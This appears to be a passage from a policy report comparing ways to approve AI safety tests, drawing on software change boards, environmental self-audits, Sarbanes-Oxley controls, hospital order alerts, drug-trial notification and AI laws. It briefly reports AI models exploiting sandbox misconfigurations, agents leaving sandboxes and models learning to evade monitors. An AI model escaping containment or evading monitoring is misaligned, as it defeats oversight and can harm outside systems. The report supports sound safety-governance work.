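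Neither the comparison nor the high approval rate proves that the boards achieved nothing. Firms send them the most complicated changes, which might have failed 6% of the time without a review, and teams may have fixed or dropped weak proposals before submitting them.

Firms shorten the usual checks for emergency changes so that they can make them quickly, yet only 1.5% of these changes caused a new incident. Less approval therefore did not produce an obvious rise in failures. The FCA suggests that staff may take special care with emergency changes, or that some failures went unrecorded because an incident was already open.

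The FCA found that firms whose arrangements for managing changes had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. It also found fewer failures at firms that made smaller, more frequent releases, which is consistent with DORA's findings. But these are correlations across a few dozen firms at most, and firms may keep the same rules for years because little has gone wrong.

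The *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), a separate survey by the software companies Puppet and CircleCI, also associates effective change management with less rigid and less manual approval. Like the DORA surveys, it can't establish whether lighter approval makes change management more effective, and both companies sell automation.

#### DORA's work since 2019

DORA's recent reports are mostly about AI tools for writing software. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a worldwide survey from the summer of 2025. In *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to estimating the financial return, DORA warns that testing and change approval must expand to handle the extra code that AI produces, or the code will pile up waiting for manual security reviews. Löbbert-Passing and Dong (2026) write in *How to unlock true ROI in software development*, a summary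 from Google Cloud, that approvals often become bottlenecks in this way.

These warnings are plausible, but they don't come from new comparisons of teams with and without outside approval. DORA's current advice, *Streamlining change approval*, still rests on the 2019 results. In one later survey, DORA asked how long a proposed change waits for a decision, with answers from under an hour to more than six months. This is a better question because a waiting time is easier to interpret than a respondent's agreement that approval is required.

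The bottleneck could easily appear in AI safety testing. If AI agents propose ten times as many tests while the same three people approve them, the queue will grow even under the same rules. But an AI developer cannot undo a break-in at another company the way a software team can usually reverse a bad change. The case for replacing a board with peer review is therefore much stronger for the romance-scam conversation than for a hacking test.

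### Environmental self-audits

Making a test easier to approve does little to encourage a company that would rather not know the result. US environmental regulators faced this problem in the 1990s. Factories often have to inspect themselves to learn whether they are obeying the law. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas sites. But an inspection creates records that a regulator or an opponent in court might later obtain, and employees who know about a violation may report it or have to testify.

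Several companies received large fines after telling regulators about problems they had discovered. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) cites the well-known case of the brewer Coors in Colorado. Their earlier theoretical paper, *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), argued that regulators could correct the incentive to avoid looking for problems by making fines depend on how hard a firm had investigated.

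#### Protection from the EPA and the states

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The policy divides a fine into a part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the law, for instance by delaying the purchase of a filter, and a "gravity" component that punishes the violation.

A company can avoid the entire gravity component of an EPA fine if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days without prompting, corrects it within 60 days, takes steps to stop it happening again and cooperates with the agency. If it finds the violation some other way and meets the other conditions, the gravity component is reduced by 75%. If a fine consisted of $70,000 for gravity and $30,000 for financial gain, a company that found the violation through a proper audit programme would pay $30,000, and one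 that found it by chance would pay $47,500. Repeated violations don't qualify, nor do those that caused or may cause serious harm.

Industry critics complained that the policy was only guidance to officials, left the rest of the fine in place and did not settle whether the EPA might prosecute. Many states went further. Privilege laws kept audit documents out of court and away from opponents in a lawsuit, and immunity laws waived penalties for violations that a company voluntarily reported and corrected. By August 2001, five states had only a privilege law, one had only an immunity law and 20 had both. The EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them.

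#### What companies reported

The EPA presented its policy as a success because about 670 organisations had used it to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. To find out what kinds of violations organisations disclosed, Pfaff and Sanchirico coded 137 cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, and compared them with more than 18,000 cases that the EPA had pursued in the ordinary way.

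Failures to report or keep proper records made up 91.5% of the violations under the Audit Policy but only 17% of those in ordinary cases. In one settlement, 511 violations were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Unreported acid can endanger firefighters, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines that the EPA had proposed before any reduction. The fines also suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious.

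A few very large cases dominate the 91.5% figure. Three of the 137 cases account for about 1,500 of the violations, while the 102 smallest account for only 359. Counting cases instead of violations might give a less extreme result. Many records of the ordinary cases also do not state the type of violation, but even if every missing entry were a reporting failure, the share of reporting failures would rise from 17% to only about 35%.

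Pfaff and Sanchirico could see only what companies chose to disclose, and neither a clean audit nor a concealed one leaves a record with the EPA. Companies may have looked only for trivial faults, or they may have audited everything, fixed the serious problems quietly and disclosed only paperwork violations. The policy also excluded the most harmful violations, which accounts for some of the difference in severity.

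*Corporate self-policing and the environment* reports a similar pattern in a later period. It compares 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had broken the law but not used the policy. Large companies were more likely than small ones to use the policy, mainly to disclose violations of reporting requirements.

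#### Whether protection increased self-inspection

There is better evidence that protection encouraged disclosure than that it encouraged inspection. In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities across the United States were more likely to disclose a violation if they had immunity for violations they disclosed, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Both the promise of leniency and the fear of being caught therefore seem to have encouraged disclosure.

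*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, reports no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. Its comparison group may explain the disagreement. Regulators had already caught all 551 companies in that group breaking the law, so those companies had probably been inspected more often than most. Compared with that group, companies that came forward would not look heavily inspected, even if inspections had prompted them to do so.

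The economist Sarah Stafford found in 2007 that hazardous waste facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they were inspected often, and that disclosure reduced their chance of another inspection. Facilities with poor records benefited most. A company therefore has a reason to admit a minor violation, since doing so does it little harm and may keep inspectors away from a larger one. This is also a less flattering explanation for the GTE batteries, although nobody has shown that this was GTE's motive.

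None of these studies counts audits. Suppose a company inspects its factory four times a year and usually keeps the results to itself. If a new law grants immunity and the company starts reporting what it finds, disclosures will rise even though the company inspects no more often than before. Measuring willingness to inspect would require records of every audit, including those that found nothing, before and after a state changed its law.

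The effect of state audit laws would be hard to isolate. States chose whether to adopt them, often under pressure from local industry, and the EPA introduced its own policy during the same few years. A rise in disclosures in Texas after its law took effect could partly reflect the state law, the EPA's policy and companies learning that others had avoided penalties.

### Internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

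Companies listed on US stock markets have less choice about whether to look for problems. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The act requires listed companies to test their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. For example, a company may have a rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also send it.

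Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report, including that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies. Section 404 requires managers to publish an assessment of the controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. Another section makes it a crime to certify a report while knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements, with a maximum sentence of 20 years if the false certification is wilful.

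The most serious kind of fault in financial controls is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or catch a significant error in the accounts. A company with even one material weakness cannot declare its controls effective.

The required assessment of financial controls works rather like a release gate, because a company can't properly file its annual report without the assessment and the signatures. But the executives also decide how thoroughly to test the controls and whether a fault is serious enough to count as a material weakness. A manager who fears investors' reaction can meet the deadline by testing superficially or judging faults leniently.

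#### Weaknesses that companies did not report

Researchers can't normally see a weakness that a company hasn't disclosed. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber therefore studied companies that later had to publish corrected accounts because of errors that could be traced to faulty controls. The weaknesses must have existed when the errors were made, so Rice and Weber checked whether the companies had reported them at the time.

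Only a minority of companies had reported their existing weaknesses in financial controls, and the proportion fell over the study period. Larger companies were less likely to report a weakness, as were those that needed outside funding, used a big audit firm or paid their auditor more for other services. Companies were more likely to report one if they were in financial distress, their auditors had put in more effort, or they had recently changed managers or auditors.

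Some of this looks like reluctance. A company about to sell shares has reason to avoid bad news, while a new finance chief can blame a weakness on their predecessor. The link with auditors' effort may instead arise because auditors who look harder find more. Rice and Weber could not fully distinguish companies that knew about a weakness and did not report it from those that had not noticed it.

The sample also includes only companies whose errors eventually came to light. It leaves out companies that caught a weakness early and never had to correct their accounts, and those whose errors nobody has yet discovered. Among the companies studied, compulsory testing and certification often failed to produce an honest warning when one was needed, but the results don't show what share of all weaknesses went unreported or how much testing companies would have done without the act.

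#### Penalties for reporting and for silence

If the consequences of staying silent were serious enough, companies would have good reason to report weak controls. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu tested this in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), again using companies that had restated their accounts. They compared what happened afterwards to companies that had warned of weak controls and those that had claimed their controls were sound.

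Rice and colleagues found no evidence that companies, managers or auditors were more likely to be penalized if they had failed to report a weakness in financial controls. Class-action lawsuits and the replacement of managers and auditors were more common where the company had reported the weakness. They suggest that an earlier warning makes it difficult for managers to claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

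An honest warning can therefore be used as evidence against the people who gave it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar worry for AI developers because it relies heavily on incidents the company reported itself. But companies that reported weaknesses may also have had worse ones, which could be why investors sued them.

There is a further problem with concluding that honesty doesn't pay. Every company in the comparison had to restate its accounts, while one of the main benefits of reporting a weakness is that the company may fix it in time to avoid a restatement. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter:

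| | Reported the weakness | Kept quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a weakness | 100 | 100 |
| Later restated their accounts | 10 | 50 |
| Faced a lawsuit after restating | 5 | 15 |

Among all the companies with a weakness, those that reported it had a 5% risk of a lawsuit, compared with 15% for those that did not. The pattern was reversed among the companies that restated, where half of those that had reported a weakness faced a lawsuit, compared with 30% of those that had not reported theirs. Studying only restatements would therefore make reporting look dangerous.

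Those figures can't serve as an estimate, and the true pattern could be the opposite. But a manager deciding whether to report a weakness is unlikely to have better figures, and will probably remember the colleague who reported one and lost their job. The fear of reporting could persist even if honest companies did better on average, because the news doesn't cover lawsuits that timely repairs prevented.

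## Comparing ways of approving tests

Some hospitals have tried two kinds of approval for the same work and recorded the results of each. An AI developer choosing a rule can learn more from this than from comparing firms that differ in many other ways. But each hospital wanted its doctors to order fewer laboratory tests or prescribe fewer antibiotics. An AI developer mostly wants its safety tests to go ahead, so a rule that succeeded in a hospital could fail in AI safety.

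### Blocking a laboratory test or warning about it

Doctors ordering laboratory tests by computer at the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group in Ohio, often ordered a test that the patient had already had that day. Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing duplicate testing*, compared two remedies. The "Hard Stop" blocked the order unless the doctor telephoned the laboratory and justified it. The "Smart Alert" only warned the doctor, who could go ahead without giving a reason. The Hard Stop stopped 92.3% of the flagged orders, and the Smart Alert stopped 42.6%.

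According to Today's Hospitalist's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (2014), doctors used the telephone route for only 3% of their orders, so the laboratory probably refused very few callers. Gary Procop, who helped lead the project, explained that if people have to take a few extra steps, "many will live without the duplicate". Orders fell because doctors didn't ask, so counting refusals would have missed most of the effect.

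Most of these orders weren't needed. When an order was blocked, the doctor saw the patient's latest result on the screen, and when the clinic extended the rule from a dozen tests to nearly 1,300, doctors asked it to remove only a handful. A researcher with an idea for a new attack on an AI model has no earlier result to look up, but a compulsory phone call might deter them as much as it deterred the doctors.

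The comparison may overstate the Hard Stop's effect. In 2014 the clinic was using hard stops at its main campus and only warnings at its regional hospitals, where half the practitioners were in private practice and many may still have been giving their orders to a clerk. If Procop and colleagues compared those sites, some of the gap comes from differences between the hospitals. Still, doctors had ignored the pop-up warning the clinic tried first.

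The Hard Stop saved $16.08 per alert and the Smart Alert saved $3.52. An earlier estimate put the Hard Stop's savings at $183,586 over two years, but *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* objects that this figure left out the time doctors spent making the calls. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted the computing time saved by requiring approval but not the hours researchers spent requesting approval.

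A hospital can also have a reason to prefer fewer tests. US hospitals must report every new positive test for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, and they face financial penalties if too many patients test positive after their third day in hospital. At one 652-bed hospital, 35 of 89 patients with positive tests had recently taken laxatives, which also cause diarrhoea. *Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital first warned doctors not to test patients on laxatives, then blocked those tests. Testing fell, but only the block lowered the official infection rate. That rate would fall whether the block removed misleading positives or hid real infections. If regulators judged an AI developer by its number of alarming findings, the developer would have a similar reason to favour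 a rule that stopped tests.

Blocking can also delay an order that the patient needs. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a randomised trial of an alert that nearly stopped doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors gave up the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under usual practice. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received a drug late, although none came to harm. Those delays were noticed because there were patients to examine, whereas a delayed AI test has no patient whose condition could reveal a problem.

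### Approving antibiotics beforehand or reviewing them later

Heavy antibiotic use leads to resistant bacteria, so many hospitals supervise prescriptions. In *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention*, Tamma, Avdic and colleagues (2016) required two teams of doctors to get permission before prescribing, while two other teams prescribed freely and received feedback afterwards. The teams swapped after four months. During the trial, the four teams admitted nearly 5,400 patients and gave antibiotics to 1,508.

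Later review reduced antibiotic use more than prior approval did. Teams that started with later review used fewer antibiotics over time, and their use levelled off when they moved to prior approval. The other two teams' use hardly changed under prior approval and fell after they switched to later review. The median was 8 days of therapy with prior approval and 6 with later review.

However, prior approval did better at the start of treatment. On the first day, 34% of patients under prior approval had treatment that broke the hospital's guidelines, compared with 57% under later review. By the third day, the figures were 41% and 36%. The first-day figures are the better guide for an AI test that could do damage in the first hour, such as an attack exercise with a route to the internet. The third-day figures are more relevant to a harmless evaluation that might take too long or lead to a wrong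 conclusion.

*Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Mehta, Haynes and colleagues, 2014) found the opposite at another academic hospital. The study covered 55,336 patients over the two years before and two years after the hospital replaced prior approval with later review. Antibiotic use had been falling, but after the change it rose, and patients stayed longer. The hospital had freed many drugs from approval but reviewed only three of them, so the rest needed neither approval nor review. A developer that stopped requiring signatures and then reviewed only a small sample of tests would be making a similar change.

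In *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing*, Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues (2024) found that use of the restricted antibiotics rose after hospitals in Alberta dropped prior approval in 2022, but not by a statistically significant amount. The effect of approval on how much people do therefore seems to vary a good deal between hospitals.

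Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, meant to compare strict prior approval of antimicrobial prescriptions with later review at four hospitals in North Carolina. The hospitals considered strict approval unworkable, largely because their leaders believed doctors would not accept it. The study therefore compared a looser form of approval, in which doctors could give the first dose before a pharmacist approved the rest, with a pharmacist's review after about three days. The pharmacists judged 41.0% of prescriptions inappropriate at the later review and 20.4% at the earlier one. They also had more information at the later review, when laboratory cultures were available for 53% of cases, compared with 28% at the earlier one.

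Of 80 doctors who answered, 25 had chosen a different antibiotic at least once to avoid dealing with the pharmacist reviewing their prescriptions. The share was 26% when approval followed the first dose and 38% under later review, a difference that could easily be chance with so few answers. Avoidance under both schemes suggests that AI researchers would still choose tests that attract less attention if review replaced approval. Getting the hospitals' own committees to agree to the two schemes took a median of 95 days.

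### Per-test approval

The main advantage of per-test approval is that an approver who examines each proposed test can stop it for a reason nobody thought to write into a rule. This matters most when a mistake can't be undone. The hospital trials are good evidence that a compulsory stop changes what people do, but much weaker evidence that it stops the right orders, because the Cleveland duplicates were mostly wasteful to begin with and the Philadelphia alert delayed treatment that patients needed.

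Requiring an approver's sign-off fails when there are too many requests for the approver to read properly, or when researchers stop making them. A company can reduce both problems by publishing the grounds for refusal, naming a deputy and requiring approval only for a short list of tests. That list might include an attack exercise with live internet access and safeguards removed, or an evaluation likely to produce usable instructions for a biological weapon, but it shouldn't include a test conversation about a romance scam.

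### Standing authorisation by risk tier

A developer can sort its tests into tiers and give permission once for everything in the lower ones. The Cleveland Clinic sorted doctors instead of tests. From November 2011, doctors who routinely used complex genetic tests had "deemed status" and could order them freely, while others had to consult one of those doctors and get approval. Today's Hospitalist reports savings of more than $700,000 in two years. People who don't need approval can still benefit from advice. Laboratory specialists also advised the doctors with deemed status, which averted over 260 more unnecessary orders.

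The military's standing permission for red teams is the closest example in security work, and it was associated with deeper tests. Standing permission can also save a lot of time. If researchers make 40 requests a month and each waits five days for an answer, the waits total 200 days. If only the riskiest 10% go to the approver, the total falls to 20 days. The approver may also answer those four requests sooner, or at least read them more carefully.

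The risk is that someone puts a dangerous test in the wrong tier. Suppose a misfiled hacking test causes an accident, and the company stops all testing for 39 days, the longest that the summer halt to Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations could have lasted. At 40 requests a month, about 52 would arrive during the halt and wait an average of 19.5 days each, or roughly 1,000 request-days. That delay alone would cancel more than five months of savings at 180 request-days a month.

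The people whose systems the model broke into would suffer too. If their loss is equivalent to another 10,000 request-days (an invented figure), the total loss from the accident is 11,000. Suppose four tests a month, or 48 a year, are dangerous and staff misfile one in 20 of them, so that about 2.4 dangerous tests a year escape review. If each has a 5% chance of causing the accident, the expected loss is 0.12 × 11,000, or 1,320 request-days a year, which is less than the annual saving of 2,160. If staff misfile one in ten, the expected loss doubles to 2,640, and the company would do better to review every test.

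This calculation may be too generous in assuming that a reviewer would have prevented the accident. Still, it shows that sorting tests by risk needs as much care as approving them. Researchers in a hurry will tend to see their own tests as low-risk, and even at Anthropic, reviewers wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments. It is safer to sort by facts that anyone can check, such as whether the test has a route to the internet, and to send doubtful cases to a higher level of review. The authorisation should also lapse when a much more capable model arrives, because the existing sandbox may not contain it.

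### Notice, with silence as consent

With default permission, a tester gives notice and may start after a set time unless somebody objects. The United States uses this arrangement for trials of new drugs in people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", an order to delay the proposed trial. The agency can also let the company start sooner. If officials are too busy to act, the trial can go ahead after the 30 days.

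In fiscal 2013, the agency's drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the 30 days. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. The rule therefore lets most trials start on a predictable date, while the agency holds back some that need more work.

The low rate of holds does not reflect the extra work and delay involved in avoiding them. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that companies routinely submit more data than necessary because they fear a hold and cannot tell what the agency wants for a first trial. Much of the delay has moved to the months before the 30-day review begins. In September the FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot in which it will review parts of an application as they become ready, so that companies can fix problems before the 30 days start. The agency is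 arguing for its own reforms, under political pressure to win trials back from China, but companies would be expected to behave this way when a refusal is damaging and the criteria are vague.

Besides the FDA's agreement, a trial also needs approval from an ethics committee and a signed contract with each hospital. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, said in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out* that the major delays in early trials arise at the trial sites rather than at the agency. Similarly, if an AI developer's security team agreed to a two-day limit but its legal team had no limit, testers might notice little improvement.

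Australia gives default permission more quickly. According to the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), an organisation running a trial under the Clinical Trial Notification scheme must notify it before using an unapproved product, but the TGA does not evaluate the data first. Under the stricter Clinical Trial Approval scheme, the TGA evaluates the data and must agree before the trial starts. TGA's *Review of the Clinical Trial Approval (CTA) Scheme* reports that approval is compulsory for most "Class 4" biologicals, which are products made from human cells, human tissues or live animal material. For everything else, the organisation running the trial chooses the scheme first, and then its ethics committee does. Nobody has ever applied for the approval scheme for a medical device, which suggests that organisations prefer notification when it is available.

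Australia's regulator can be less involved because an ethics committee reviews each trial first. The TGA's *How we regulate Australian clinical trials that use unapproved therapeutic goods* states that the committee must approve every such trial, weigh its risks and monitor it. The committee is supposed to choose the notification route only if it has the expertise to judge the product's safety. Neither country allows an experiment on people to go ahead solely because the regulator has not responded.

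For AI testing, 30 days would be far too long, since the model might have changed by then. Two or three working days seem more reasonable for a test of moderate risk, such as a new evaluation in a sealed sandbox that has already passed its checks. Automatic approval at the deadline fails if an overloaded approver lets a dangerous test through unread, or gets into the habit of placing a hold on anything unfamiliar just before time runs out. Requiring approvers to write down the reason for each hold and the conditions for lifting it would make that habit harder to keep up. A test that could break into another company's systems should still need explicit approval.

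### Review after the test

The antibiotic trials are the best evidence for letting work start and reviewing it later. The reviewer knows more by then, and the tester doesn't have to wait. But in the North Carolina trial, pharmacists reached only 2,692 of 8,593 eligible patients (31%) across both arrangements. A company that promises to review every test may similarly review only about a third of them.

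Reviewing a random selection of tests would at least stop researchers from learning which ones nobody reads. The company could review every test that triggered an alarm and, say, one in ten of the others. It would also need to tell testers what the reviewers found, since doctors in the hospital trials received feedback.

Reviewing tests after they run suits evaluations of a model with its ordinary safeguards, where the worst likely outcome is a wrong answer or wasted computing, but not tests that could let a model escape. Anthropic learned this when its checks on samples of transcripts missed breaches for months.

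### An approver outside the product line

A manager who must launch a product in June has a reason to refuse a test that might delay it until August. The company can instead leave the decision to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, such as a safety or security lead who reports separately to the board. The Pentagon's testing office, for example, pressed for more realistic attacks than commanders would allow.

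Requiring approval from outside the team also has drawbacks. In DORA's surveys, software teams that needed outside approval worked more slowly and had no fewer failures, although the surveys can't show that the approval caused this. An outsider may not understand the test, and a security lead who expects blame for a leak but no credit for a discovery can be as obstructive as a product manager. Judging approvers on useful tests completed as well as accidents avoided would help correct that incentive.

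Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for outside auditors that would also suit an internal approver. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and the industry, with standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Researchers should likewise not be able to choose the approver most likely to agree. Australian trial organisers can choose their ethics committee, which could tempt some to look for a lenient one.

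An independent approver is most useful for a test whose result could delay a release. For a routine sandbox check, a knowledgeable colleague on the same team is probably better.

### A signature to skip a test

A company can also require a signature from anyone who drops a planned test, so that skipping it is no longer the easy choice. Google DeepMind already does something like this for its main capability assessment.

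Evidence on requiring managers to sign for skipping a test is indirect. American executives have to sign for their companies' financial controls, but most of the companies that later corrected their accounts because of weak controls had not reported those weaknesses beforehand. Requiring a signature can ensure that a form is completed without making the work behind it thorough. Managers may also run a token version of a test to avoid signing for skipping it, so the company needs to specify a minimum length or number of attempts.

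The requirement works only for tests that somebody can list in advance, such as the standard evaluations before a release or a repeat of an old attack after a repair, so it can't reveal attacks that nobody has thought of. It would be useful to extend the requirement by treating a long-delayed request as a skipped test. For example, if a researcher's request went unanswered for ten days, the approver would have to sign a statement that the company was going without the result.

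### Automated checks in place of a signature

A computer can check in seconds, before every run, whether a sandbox has an open route to the internet. After its July incidents, Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. It is easy to write a rule that describes such faults, but a tired person can easily overlook them. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than its new ones.

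Automated checks miss faults that nobody has described, such as the unknown flaws through which OpenAI's agents left their sandbox. They also raise false alarms. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an intensive care unit's alert about duplicate orders that was wrong so often that doctors frequently overrode it, sometimes without reading it. If the check blocks the test, as Cleveland's did, a false alarm means that whoever wanted the test has to make a phone call or go without it.

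A further difficulty is that AI models can learn from whatever blocks them. Anthropic modified the training version of its monitor to avoid rewarding models for evading it. The problem is smaller in ordinary testing, because the model isn't learning from the run.

Only automation can realistically check thousands of test runs, like the 141,006 that Anthropic had to search in July. It works best when a person can review the cases that the software can't judge. For example, a test that fails its automated check for an unclear reason could wait for manual review, as some of Anthropic's training environments did.

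### Safe harbour for findings

Unlike the designs above, which all deal with permission to run a test, a safe harbour deals with what happens to the tester or the company as a result of it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) finds that none of seven leading AI developers had policies that fully protected outside researchers who tested their models in good faith. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited such research, so a researcher who tried to bypass a model's safeguards risked losing their account or being sued. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour.

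People who look for security flaws in ordinary software are better protected than those who test AI. Many companies promise not to take legal action against software researchers, and the US Justice Department has safeguards for good-faith research. Stanford HAI argues in a brief that similar promises would make AI evaluations more numerous, diverse and independent. That is plausible, but the brief is based on company policies and the authors' own experience of testing, and it does not include a count of research that people abandoned.

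A developer's own employees may fear dismissal, as researchers at OpenAI said they did in October, but not the loss of an account. The company may fear that its findings will be used in a lawsuit. It can promise its employees protection on its own, provided it states clearly what they may test and whom they may tell, but only a government can limit how a regulator or court uses the results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours that protect good-faith research and auditing only if auditors follow established best practices. They also want safe harbours to avoid a "liability gap", which would open if a company could escape responsibility for leaving a danger in place by labelling its knowledge of that danger an audit finding. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting the finding for a fixed period, during which the company would have to fix the fault. Judging by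 American experience with environmental audits, such protection is more likely to increase how much companies disclose than how much they inspect.

A safe harbour suits tests that lawyers discourage because of what the results might reveal, and tests that are legally risky to run, such as those for illegal images. It won't help a researcher who is waiting in a five-day approval queue.

### Laws and commitments that require testing

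California, the European Union and the White House have each adopted rules or commitments that push large AI developers to test their models or submit to outside checks. These measures could make approvers more willing to approve tests, because a company that must produce results has to let someone run the tests.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of those assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. If they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, they must also send summaries of those assessments to the state. The law does not prescribe particular tests,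 so developers have considerable freedom to decide what their frameworks require.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it is exempt, which removes one small reason to avoid running such tests. The exemption does not protect a company whose model escapes from the evaluation and attacks somebody else.

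In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories commit to giving evaluation teams adequate time, staff, computing power and access to the model, and in many cases to bringing in independent evaluators. They also offer a limited safe harbour by promising not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test released models under set conditions.

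Neither SB 53 nor the code specifies who in a company may approve or refuse a test, or how quickly they must answer. The code's commitment to adequate time and access comes closest. A company would have trouble showing that it had met this commitment if an approver kept an evaluation team waiting until it no longer had time to do the work properly. Neither SB 53 nor the code would give much help to a researcher who wanted to run an extra test that no framework or code calls for.

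The newer White House accord is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed up to it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments announced by early December do not cover permission to run a test, but the January standards could. For instance, they might set a deadline for answering requests and require companies to record the tests they refuse or postpone, so that the auditors could count them.
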